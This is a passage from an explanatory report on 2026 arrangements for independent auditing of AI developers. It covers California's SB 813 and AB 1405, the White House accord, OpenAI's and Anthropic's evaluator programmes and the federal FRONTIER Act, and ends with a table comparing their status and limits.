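California's plans went furthest. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The November advice would make outside testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, but it has no force until legislators act. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in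 January. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations, according to CNBC.

OpenAI said its assessor contracts support its commitments under the White House accord, so the accord seems to have had some influence even though it is voluntary. But the contracts also followed the Hugging Face attack and Altman's promise, and any one of the three might have been enough to prompt them.

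| Arrangement | Status | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator who reports to independent directors | Each company chooses its own auditor |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Under way | Access close to that of staff; no veto over METR's findings | Anthropic chooses the evaluators and pays Accenture |
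| OpenAI's assessor contracts | Pilot announced in November 2026 | Technical access for four organisations, with published findings | Narrow scopes; limits on contact with staff |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | A framework for independent verification organisations | Compulsory testing at every stage would need a further law |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct | Being registered doesn't show that an audit was thorough |
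| Advice from California's expert group | Published in November 2026; not binding | Compulsory testing, licensed auditors whom the state might assign, and unredacted findings for regulators | Needs legislation |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Federal testing requirements and licensed verification organisations | Has no effect unless Congress passes it |
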